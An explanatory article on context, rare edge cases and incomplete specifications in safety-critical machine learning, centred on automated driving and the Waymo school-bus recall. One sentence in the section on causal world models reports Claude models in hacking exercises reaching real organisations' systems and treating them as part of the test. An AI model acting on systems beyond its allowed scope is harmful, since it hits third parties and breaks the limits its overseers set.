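# Encoding real-world context and rare edge cases in safety-critical machine learning

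## What are context and edge cases?

Machine learning produces software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its use is safety-critical when an error can injure or kill, such as in steering a driverless taxi, reading a scan for signs of cancer, or warning a pilot of another aircraft. What the software should do in these uses often depends on context, the surrounding facts that a person takes in at a glance but would struggle to list. A related difficulty is that the software keeps encountering edge cases, which are situations that were rare or absent in its examples. Most of the public record of both problems comes from automated driving, because its failures happen on open roads.

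### How a model learns

A computer receives a camera picture as a grid of numbers, three million of them for a colour picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. To build a program that finds pedestrians, developers gather many thousands of street pictures, called the training data, and people mark the pedestrians in each one. These marks are the labels. The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out arbitrary, so the output is useless at first. For each picture, a training program compares the output with the label, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and applies it. After enough rounds, the output agrees with the labels most of the time. A driving model can learn the same way from recordings of human drivers, whose steering and braking serve as the labels.

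Developers then test the model on pictures they kept out of training. If it does well, it has generalised beyond the training examples. But the held-back pictures usually come from the same cameras, cities and months as the rest, so a good score only shows that the model works on similar pictures. Statisticians call the pattern of what turns up, and how often, a distribution. A good score on one distribution is weak evidence of how well the model will do on another.

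In conventional software, an inspector can read a rule such as "if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance, brake" and judge whether it is the right rule. A trained pedestrian detector has no such rule to read. Its code runs a formula using the model's parameters, and nobody can point to the parameter that holds the meaning of "pedestrian". *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), a paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, treats "pedestrian" as an emergent phenomenon relative to pixel values, because the concept belongs to a level of meaning that the separate numbers lack. The developers' intentions enter only indirectly, through their choice of pictures and labels, and training optimises agreement with the labels, not the goal of hitting nobody. A specification, which is an explicit statement of what the system must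 do, therefore has to come from outside the model. The semantic gap is the difference between what people intend and what the specification covers.

### The same objects, different behaviour

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares two scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's pole, which is fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they intend to, and then drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds a loose pole with a stop sign at the top. The car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Both scenes contain the same objects: one person, one pole and one stop sign. But a car that treated the second scene like the first would stop, find nobody crossing, and drive into the roadworks.

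The deciding fact is whether the pole is in the ground, but the camera may not see its foot. Koopman considers other clues. High-visibility clothing suggests a worker. Visible roadworks would help, but they may be round the corner. Another clue is whether the pole's foot touches the road surface or stands beside it. A detailed map might list the permanent signs, but maps contain errors, and some vehicles lack maps for some places. No clue is enough alone, since a worker in a high-visibility jacket could lean on a fixed pole on the way home.

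Schools provide more examples. Drivers must obey a crossing guard's stop paddle when the guard holds it out, but not when it hangs at the guard's side. The stop sign on a school bus applies only when it is extended. Drivers should ignore a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt. In each case, correctly recognising the stop sign is not enough to determine what the car should do. That also depends on context, which for safety means the facts around an object or event that change what the right behaviour is.

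### Three kinds of edge case

For a learned system, an edge case is a situation that is underrepresented in or missing from its training data. The data can lack a particular kind of object. At runway crossings on naval air stations, for example, Koopman has seen stop signs that require drivers to yield to jet fighters, and few training sets will contain such signs.

An edge case can also be an attribute of a familiar object. Koopman's team tested an early perception system, the part of the software that identifies objects from sensor readings, and found that it had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data included plenty of people but apparently no rain or construction zones, and so nobody in a yellow raincoat.

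An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things, such as a person holding up a stop sign. Suppose a training set has 100,000 pictures, with people in 40,000, stop signs in 2,000, and a person holding up a stop sign in three. You could not tell from the totals for people and stop signs that the combination makes up only 0.003 per cent of the data. A model that treated every stop sign as fixed would be right on 1,997 of the 2,000, or 99.85 per cent, so training would have very little error to correct. Ordinary things combine in a vast number of ways, so these gaps add up to what statisticians call a heavy tail.

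### Corner cases, outliers and unfamiliar data

Researchers use several terms for context and edge cases, and do not agree on them. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* and found no unified definition of an edge case and no numerical threshold for "rare". They adopt Vater and colleagues' extension of Koopman's definition, in which an edge case is a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention. "Rare" here still means frequent enough to cause problems for a full-scale fleet. Most drivers will never meet a situation that arises once in ten million kilometres, but a fleet that covers a million kilometres a day will meet it about every ten days. The definition includes "novel" to cover things like electric scooters, which were an edge case when they first appeared but soon stopped being rare.

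Vater and colleagues also distinguish edge cases from corner cases. In their usage, an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as very poor visibility, while a corner case combines several values that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. Koopman's stop sign would be a corner case under this definition. The distinction is useful, but most papers ignore it, and Rahmani and colleagues themselves review both under one heading.

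An outlier, or anomaly, is a data point far from the expected values. Some outliers don't affect driving, such as an odd object in a field well away from the road. Conversely, high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn can be dangerous together even when each reading is unremarkable. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) defines edge cases as statistical outliers on the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. These examples count against that definition, as does a worker with a stop sign, who is well within any city ODD.

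In 2020, Breitenstein and colleagues proposed sorting corner cases, broadly defined as unexpected situations, by how hard they are to detect. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021) added everyday examples to the scheme in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*. The table lists the levels from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Level | What departs from the expected | Examples |
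|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the camera's values | A leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The look of the whole scene | Heavy snow; traffic on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | The kind of thing in view | A bear in a residential street; a person with a wheeled walker |
| Scene | The number or the place of familiar things | A demonstration; a fallen tree on the road |
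| Scenario | The course of events over time | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer; overtaking a cyclist |

Benchmarks as recent as *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a test set for driving planners, still cite these levels. They suit a camera engineer well but are less suited to questions of context, because the hand-held stop sign fits two of them. It is a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, which belongs to the scene level, and the worker will turn it round in a minute, which belongs to the scenario level. The scheme also includes some situations that appear in the model's training data, such as overtaking a cyclist, because they carry a risk of collision. Those situations are hazards, but they are not edge cases in the sense used for training data.

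Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that examples of this kind reflect what people find difficult. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, yet BMW and Daimler have Level 3 systems, which drive while a person stands by to take over, that work in nothing except traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case by the training data instead. Write x for a sensor reading, y for its correct label, and P for the distribution of the training data. A new case is a corner case if and only if

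P(x, y) ≈ 0,

that is, if the training data give that reading and label together a probability of almost zero. They divide such cases by where the novelty lies. Cityscapes, a collection of street pictures, contains no bad weather and no aeroplanes. For a model trained on it, a foggy street is a "co-variate" corner case, since the whole picture looks new and its contents are familiar. An aeroplane on a clear street is a "semantic" one, a new kind of thing in a familiar-looking picture.

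An advantage of this definition is that it can be checked against a data set, but someone must first choose a measure of closeness. No two photographs match pixel for pixel, so a literal reading would make nearly every new picture a corner case. One method Schmidt and colleagues propose uses the distance to the nearest training examples in the model's internal representation. The hand-held stop sign also doesn't fit either subtype well, because "person" and "stop sign" are both known labels and the street looks ordinary. Schmidt and colleagues accept that some cases depend on information outside the single picture, such as knowing to drive slowly past parked cars because a child may appear, and they leave events over time to later work.

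Their approach borrows from research on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which a model was trained. Koopman illustrates the idea with a chart that shows data from dry days and wet days as two clusters of points. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between the clusters, while a frozen or flooded road falls far outside both. The model has no basis for handling frozen or flooded roads, and people usually respond by collecting data from those conditions. Spilled oil on a dry road belongs to the distribution that the developers meant to sample, but it is so rare that their sample missed it. Collecting more data on dry days would eventually capture the oil, but never ice.

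### Triggering conditions and the four areas

Safety engineers had another reason to want new vocabulary, because their older methods are designed to find faults and a learned system can cause harm even when every part works. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), covers this problem in ISO 21448, its standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The standard addresses hazards caused by insufficiencies in a system free of faults. An insufficiency can be in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that was left out and that the system therefore cannot process, or in performance, such as a sensor range that is too short.

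A triggering condition is the feature of a situation that sets off such a weakness. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The weakness is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake. That circumstance can be ordinary. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), it is a slower car ahead on a curve, which is dangerous only because the radar's field of view is too narrow for bends.

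ISO 21448 sorts scenarios, which are described sequences of events, into four areas according to whether the developers know of the scenario and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. Area 1 is known and not hazardous, area 2 is known and hazardous, area 3 is unknown and hazardous, and area 4 is unknown and not hazardous. Suppose a car would drive off from a stop sign held by a worker, and no engineer has thought of this scenario. It is in area 3. It moves to area 2 when an engineer writes it down, and to area 1 when the problem is successfully repaired. According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk in area 2 explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk in area 3 is low enough.

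Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how dangerous they are. A thousand scenarios that each occur once in a billion kilometres have a combined rate of once in a million kilometres, the same as ten scenarios that each occur once in ten million kilometres. These rates don't account for how severe the resulting crashes would be.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definition of a triggering condition depends on that term. The standard's diagrams explain hazardous behaviour through triggering conditions, which makes the explanation circular. Putze and colleagues propose starting from harm to people and calling a behaviour hazardous if it can lead to a potential source of harm.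 This definition is broad enough to include behaviour that would normally be unremarkable. In their example, an automated car follows a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car can barely observe the ice and keeps its usual distance, and the hazardous behaviour is its failure to drop back.

### Rare for people and rare in the data

In an article by the technology news outlet Tech Brew, Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, illustrates edge cases with a person walking down the street carrying a disco ball. The article adds that many robotaxi mishaps, such as trouble with school buses, are not edge cases because the situations are fairly common. An edge case in this sense is a situation that is rare in human experience.

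Koopman rejects that test. He counts a situation as an edge case for a machine if the training data under-represent it, however common it is on the street. His examples are deliberately mundane: shorts in winter, an ice cream truck in winter, and high-visibility vests for a system whose training avoided construction zones. Conversely, an object as rare as a disco ball can become ordinary for the model if a developer stages a thousand examples for training. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) similarly treats rarity as subjective, so it measures rarity against a fixed set of known scenarios.

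Koopman goes further and holds that, unless equipment is defective, any mistake by an automated vehicle shows by definition that it met an edge case. He expects objections, and his own report that extra training on a problem sometimes fails to fix it supports a good one. If a model still errs after developers have added plenty of examples, the situation is no longer under-represented in the data, and calling it "under-represented" means only that the model mishandled it. The definition of Schmidt and colleagues has the opposite problem, because a situation stops being a corner case once it enters the training set, whether or not the car then handles it better. The term is most useful when it means a shortage of examples that someone could confirm by examining the training data, without assuming the cause of any particular failure before investigating it.

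## Why did robotaxis keep passing stopped school buses?

From the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had to explain the incidents to a federal regulator. It said its cars had begun to yield to the buses as they should, then moved off because of a second rule, about not getting in the way. It did not attribute the incidents to a shortage of training examples.

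To stop traffic, a US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. In Texas, where the best-documented incidents took place, drivers must stop for these signals and stay stopped, so a driver who stops but moves off too early also breaks the law.

### Atlanta and Austin

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, learned of the problem from a media report. Its notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation on 17 October, describes the incident. On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. It turned left again and drove down the whole left side of the bus, past the extended stop arm.

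Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025). The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car may well have been unable to see it at first. But the car then drove directly past the arm, so poor visibility is a weaker explanation for the rest of the manoeuvre.

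Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has had cameras on the stop arms of all its buses since 2016. By late October, the cameras had recorded Waymo cars passing buses illegally 12 times. NewsNation reported that in some of the videos, the car stops briefly and then steers around the bus seconds later. In others, it passes the first of the bus's two stop arms, stops abruptly beside the bus, and then passes the second, or it does not stop at all.

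Other cities may have had incidents that nobody recorded. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, but a district without cameras on its buses learns of a violation only if someone happens to see it. NHTSA noted that Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

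### Two sensible rules in conflict

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form it submitted on 10 December for a safety recall. In a safety recall, a manufacturer formally admits a defect and repairs it. Waymo's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do the whole driving task, has features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The aim is reasonable, since a car blocking a bus that is trying to pull out delays everyone on board.

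These features had existed for some time without causing this problem. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, a car would correctly slow or stop for a school bus, but while it waited, the system sometimes inferred that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was out.

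The rules "stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't block a bus" can conflict, but human drivers rarely notice because they know that a bus letting children off is not trying to go anywhere. Waymo's software needed either to predict this correctly or to have an explicit priority between the two rules. The update set that priority, so avoiding obstruction no longer comes before staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

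The semantic gap here was a missing or wrong priority between two rules, and it did no visible harm until engineers changed a different part of the system. This weakens the common argument that a long record of safe driving shows a system is safe. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, a month before the release that exposed the conflict, so none of those miles tested the software that failed. Koopman raised this possibility as a question in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He argued that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, safe miles driven on earlier software had not predicted how the cars would behave around school buses.

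Koopman also wrote that he would expect rare situations with special rules to cause trouble for end-to-end machine learning, in which one model is trained to go from sensor readings to driving. He did not claim that such trouble caused the incidents, and Waymo's account points to an interaction between prediction and a particular set of features.

Waymo's account may not cover every incident. It concerns cars that were "stopped or stopping" for a bus, which fits poorly with the videos of cars that never stopped. Waymo had blamed visibility for what happened in Atlanta. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, while the Austin district counted 19 violations from the start of the school year to 20 November. The other seven may be due to differences in counting or to another cause.

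### A repair that did not end the incidents

The first event that Waymo later traced to the conflict also happened on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events identified the behaviour, and on 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a hotfix, a correction made outside the normal schedule. The cars received it in stages between 5 and 17 November.

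Waymo wrote to the Austin district on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, including five since Waymo's letter. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The lawyers concluded that the updates were not working as intended, or as quickly as required.

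The complaint about speed was the better founded of the two. The most recent violation in the district's count was on 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so the cars in all five incidents may still have been running the old software. The incidents show that Waymo reassured the district too early, but not whether the repair worked.

The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but refused to suspend service because it believed the updates were sufficient. Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety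 drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking software to keep away from the buses, but as far as he knew, it did neither.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall officially recorded the repair but did not change how the vehicles drove.

The violations continued after the 17 November repair. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports more in Austin through December and January, and another on 25 March. By some point in January, the district had counted about two dozen in total, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Roughly five of these came in the eight or so weeks after the repair, or about 0.6 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before it. The numbers are small, and the weeks after the repair included the school holidays, so the true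 improvement may be smaller than the difference in these rates. But the figures are consistent with a repair that removed one cause of the violations and left others in place.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, published its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

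Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was a clear day, already light. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless vehicles from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash. The Waymo car was the only one that the NTSB describes as stopping before it passed.

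This incident can be explained without the conflict between rules. Even a perfect instruction to stay stopped for a bus with active signals fails if the system accepts a person's mistaken report that the signals are off. The car responded correctly at first, and its request for help made the outcome worse, so a human in the loop can introduce errors as well as catch them.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the system or an assistant could decide to pass a stopped school bus. Waymo's reply was due on 20 January, eight days after the incident.

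The NTSB's preliminary findings do not explain why the assistant answered "No" or show what the assistant could see. They also do not establish whether remote assistants had a role in the other incidents, including one on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for any of the incidents yet.

### The comparison with human drivers

As part of its defence, Waymo reported no collisions in any of the incidents covered by the recall. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That figure covers driving in general, not performance around school buses. On school buses specifically, Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, 2025) that the November updates had made its cars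 better than human drivers.

People often break this law too. The Austin district mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses between August and about the start of December 2025, and officials say the vast majority of violations involve human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus.

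Waymo's 19 violations are about one in 350 of the district's total. Whether that is better or worse than the human rate depends on how often its cars encountered stopped buses. If they accounted for one in 100 of all encounters, the human rate would give about 67 violations, and Waymo's record would be much better. At one in 1,000, the human rate would give about seven, and Waymo's record would be nearly three times worse. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that figure, outsiders can't check either claim.

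Waymo has also accepted that a good crash record is not sufficient. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo director of product management, told Good Morning America that people should not expect perfection, but that "just operating safely isn't enough" and the cars have to follow the rules.

### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the recall repair was adequate and try to establish what caused the incidents that followed it. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an article on the news site Bot Mutiny based on the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025. NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential.

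The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 25 in the 50 weeks after. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.5. The comparison also depends on how much the fleet drove in each period. NHTSA reported that most incidents came after the fix, but the Austin district's published figures show 19 violations before it and only a handful known from the months after. NHTSA presumably drew on other cities, later months or Waymo's own reports.

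Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a statement carried by The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that is right, the problem may have become much rarer, but a lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of encounters and violations, because citations depend on a camera or a witness and few school buses run over the summer. The query was still open on 20 November, when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported two further Waymo recalls on other matters.

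## Why can acceptable behaviour not be fully specified in advance?

Waymo's engineers could add the missing priority between their two school-bus rules once they had seen cars get it wrong, but writing down every such priority before a car goes on the road is far harder. A specification guarantees good behaviour only under assumptions about the world, and nobody can list all the assumptions that might fail on a city street. People also disagree about how safe a car has to be, so part of the specification is still in dispute.

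### What a specification takes for granted

In 1997, the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson separated three things that are easy to confuse. Requirements (R) are what people want to be true in the world, such as that the car hits no pedestrians. Domain assumptions (D) are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, such as how much grip a road gives. The specification (S) states what the machine must do. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation between them as

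D, S ⊨ R,

which means that whenever the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement holds too.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and its specification, S, requires it to apply the brakes fully within half a second of a pedestrian appearing 25 metres ahead. On a dry road the car might slow by 7 metres per second every second. It covers 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops after 20.7 metres. On packed snow it might slow by only 2 metres per second every second and would need about 55 metres to stop. The car hits the pedestrian even though it has met its specification. An inspector who checked the car against S would find nothing wrong, because the false statement is in D.

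Engineers can list an assumption like "the road is dry", but Bennaceur and colleagues point out that when a system learns from data, many of its assumptions are implicit. In the braking example, "a pedestrian appears" means "the detector outputs 'pedestrian'", and the detector does this reliably only for people who resemble those in its training pictures. The safety argument therefore depends on assuming that resemblance, which nobody can define exactly.

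Bennaceur and colleagues looked for such assumptions by running a braking system with a learned pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The failures they found included cases with small children, bad weather and pedestrians crossing from left to right. An engineer might have anticipated the first two, but hardly anyone would list "pedestrians cross from right to left" as an assumption.

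The relation also shows how a developer can respond to such a failure. The developer can change S, for instance by retraining the detector or making the car drive more slowly, or change R to describe more precisely what people need. The developer can also change D by declaring that the system is not meant for thick fog. That makes the logic valid again, but the car still has to detect when fog arrives.

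Bennaceur and colleagues discard failures outside the intended conditions, so their results depend on how people define those conditions. They do not claim to find every failure, since the search covers only the factors people included.

### What counts as a pedestrian?

The requirement "detect pedestrians" does not specify who counts as a pedestrian. A person in a wheelchair is not on foot, but a car must brake for them as it would for someone walking. However, the software that predicts where people will go may need to put wheelchair users in a separate category, because they cannot step up onto a kerb to get out of the way.

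Whether the software recognises a person inside an inflatable dinosaur costume doesn't matter if the car brakes for any large object in its path, but it matters a great deal if the car is designed to nudge slowly past harmless obstacles such as empty boxes.

A self-driving car should ignore a mannequin in a shop window. It should usually brake for one lying in the road, because it may be unable to tell in time that the figure is not a person. On a test track, engineers use dummies to check the brakes, so a detector that correctly distinguished dummies from people could fail the test because the car would not brake.

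A person's reflection in a window is a false alarm for the emergency brake, since nobody is standing where the camera sees them. But a reflection at a corner can reveal a real person who is about to walk out, and the car should take that into account when choosing its speed.

How soon a car needs to identify a figure ahead depends on its speed. The car in the earlier example needs 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it can safely wait before identifying a figure 150 metres away. From 130 km/h it would need about 111 metres, so identifying a person at 150 metres would be urgent.

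Finally, suppose a child is standing behind a parked van and only their feet are visible beneath it. Someone labelling test pictures might count a pedestrian only if half the body is visible, which would make scores easy to compare. But the feet alone are enough reason to slow down. A careful driver outside a school would slow down even if no child were visible, and no requirement on the detector can express that because the picture contains no pedestrian to detect.

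The right answers to these questions depend on how the car will use the information, so a longer definition of "pedestrian" would not settle them. Engineers therefore can't finish the requirement for the detector until they know how the rest of the system will use its output, and they may have to revisit it whenever that use changes.

### Where the semantic gap comes from

The pedestrian questions are small examples of the semantic gap. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), which draws on engineering, ethics and law, traces the gap to three causes.

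One reason is the environment. A city street contains many kinds of people and vehicles, and it keeps changing. Burton and colleagues expect people to alter their behaviour in response to automated cars. For example, if pedestrians learn that driverless cars always give way, they may step out more often. A description of the street written before the cars arrived could then become inaccurate.

The complexity of the system itself is another cause. In machine learning, developers can supply examples of a pedestrian instead of a definition, but Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty from building the system to checking it. In their example, a detector gives an object an 83 per cent probability of being a pedestrian. In the next video frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 per cent for a human and 67 per cent for a road sign. Nobody can decide whether that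 is acceptable without a statement of what the detector was supposed to do.

The remaining cause is that people hand decisions to the machine. Makers of ordinary cars specify how the brakes and steering respond, and leave the driver to judge whether a child on the pavement looks likely to run. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

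This third cause probably best explains why the problem is new. Streets were just as unpredictable for human drivers, and nobody can interpret a driver's brain any better than a model's parameters. Examiners could still license drivers after a short test because they could assume that new drivers already shared most of their understanding of people, roads and danger, which developers cannot assume about a self-driving car.

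Safety engineers also need to know which kind of shortcoming led to a failure. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses ISO 21448's distinction between specification insufficiencies and performance insufficiencies. A practical test is to ask whether a system that met its specification perfectly could still cause the harm. If it could, the specification was insufficient; otherwise, the performance was. For example, a specification that treats every stop sign as fixed is insufficient for Koopman's construction worker, who holds a stop sign, and better sign recognition won't help. If the specification does cover hand-held signs but the model mistakes the worker's sign for a fixed one, the performance is insufficient, and more training examples might help.

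The division is less clear for learned components, because their training data partly serve as their specification. If the specification is "detect people", the trouble that Koopman's team found with bright yellow clothing is a performance insufficiency. It is also a specification insufficiency, because the developers could have required the training data to include rainwear and work clothes but did not. Only the second description would prompt the developers to ask what other clothing they had left out.

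### Models of cause and effect

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes describing the environment more systematically, using a model that a computer can check. The model records which conditions cause which others, how probable they are, and what limits the system must respect. It is intended for finding hazards, deriving safety requirements from them, and monitoring the system while it runs.

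Recording what causes each condition helps engineers estimate how often conditions occur together. Suppose the road is slippery 10 per cent of the time and the camera's view is poor 10 per cent of the time. An engineer who listed these as separate entries and treated them as unrelated would expect them together 1 per cent of the time. If rain always causes both and nothing else causes either, they coincide 10 per cent of the time, ten times as often as the engineer expected. The combination is dangerous because the car detects people later and also needs a longer distance to stop.

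Zou and colleagues, who use driving examples, claim too much when they say that their method provides a means of closing the semantic gap, because the model can show how rain affects braking only if someone has included rain. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write and run software, argues more generally that any formal description of the world is itself a model, so a proof based on it can expose assumptions and narrow the gap but cannot certify that the gap is closed. In one of its examples, the company Anthropic ran hacking exercises in which the instructions stated that its Claude models had no internet access. This crucial assumption was false because a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In three of 141,006 runs that were later reviewed, the models reached real systems belonging to three organisations and treated them as part of the exercise.

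*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), which shares two authors with the causal proposal, is more cautious. It states that a combination of extensions to conventional safety methods "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

### Requirements that fall behind the software

Developers also struggle to keep track of the requirements they do know about. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, engineering documents, operating procedures, incident reports, unstated expectations and experts' knowledge. The software also changes faster than these sources do.

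Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied this in the car industry. "Requirements debt" is their term for requirements that have become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that will cost more to fix the longer a company waits. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each, mostly from the Swedish car industry and its suppliers. They coded more than 800 transcript passages and grouped them into themes.

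They describe several ways the debt builds up. After retraining, a model may no longer behave as documented, which they call semantic drift. New software can arrive faster than engineers can test it. A better camera or radar changes the data that other components receive, and engineers may put off recalibrating them. New abilities also bring requirements that nobody writes down. A system that starts predicting where pedestrians will walk needs requirements for how accurate its predictions must be and how many seconds ahead it must look, but neither is in the old documents. Rules also vary by place. One engineering manager said that crash-safety tests once shared across Europe were being adjusted for each country.

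Saeeda and Abraham conclude that the main cause is a mismatch in speed, more than carelessness. That is plausible, but their study is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common or dangerous they are. The interviewees talked about changing requirements, and the researchers inferred much of the "debt" from what they said. The study doesn't measure whether companies with more debt have more failures. Some of the support is also thin. For example, the category for test results made obsolete by new computing hardware rests on one interviewee's remark about a future move to quantum computers. They count 13 companies, but their list of interviewees includes only 11.

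One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement was that any regression, meaning something a new version does worse, be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". For example, an update might detect cyclists better at night but children slightly worse in rain. Test scores can't determine whether that exchange is acceptable, so someone has to decide how much each change matters.

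### Better than average, or careful every time?

By a common standard, a driverless car is acceptable if it is safer than human drivers overall. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a positive risk balance, usually measured by deaths per mile. Even this simple target requires choices, such as whether to include drunk drivers in the comparison. The comparison should also use roads like those the car will use, since a national average mixes motorways with city streets.

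The standard is attractive because it is based on the number of deaths. If human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and driverless cars would kill 50, every delay in replacing the drivers leads to more deaths, even if some of those 50 deaths come from mistakes that no person would make.

But the total does not show who is harmed. Suppose human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars kill 15 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths have halved, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 75 per cent. The people who benefit are mostly those who chose to ride in the cars.

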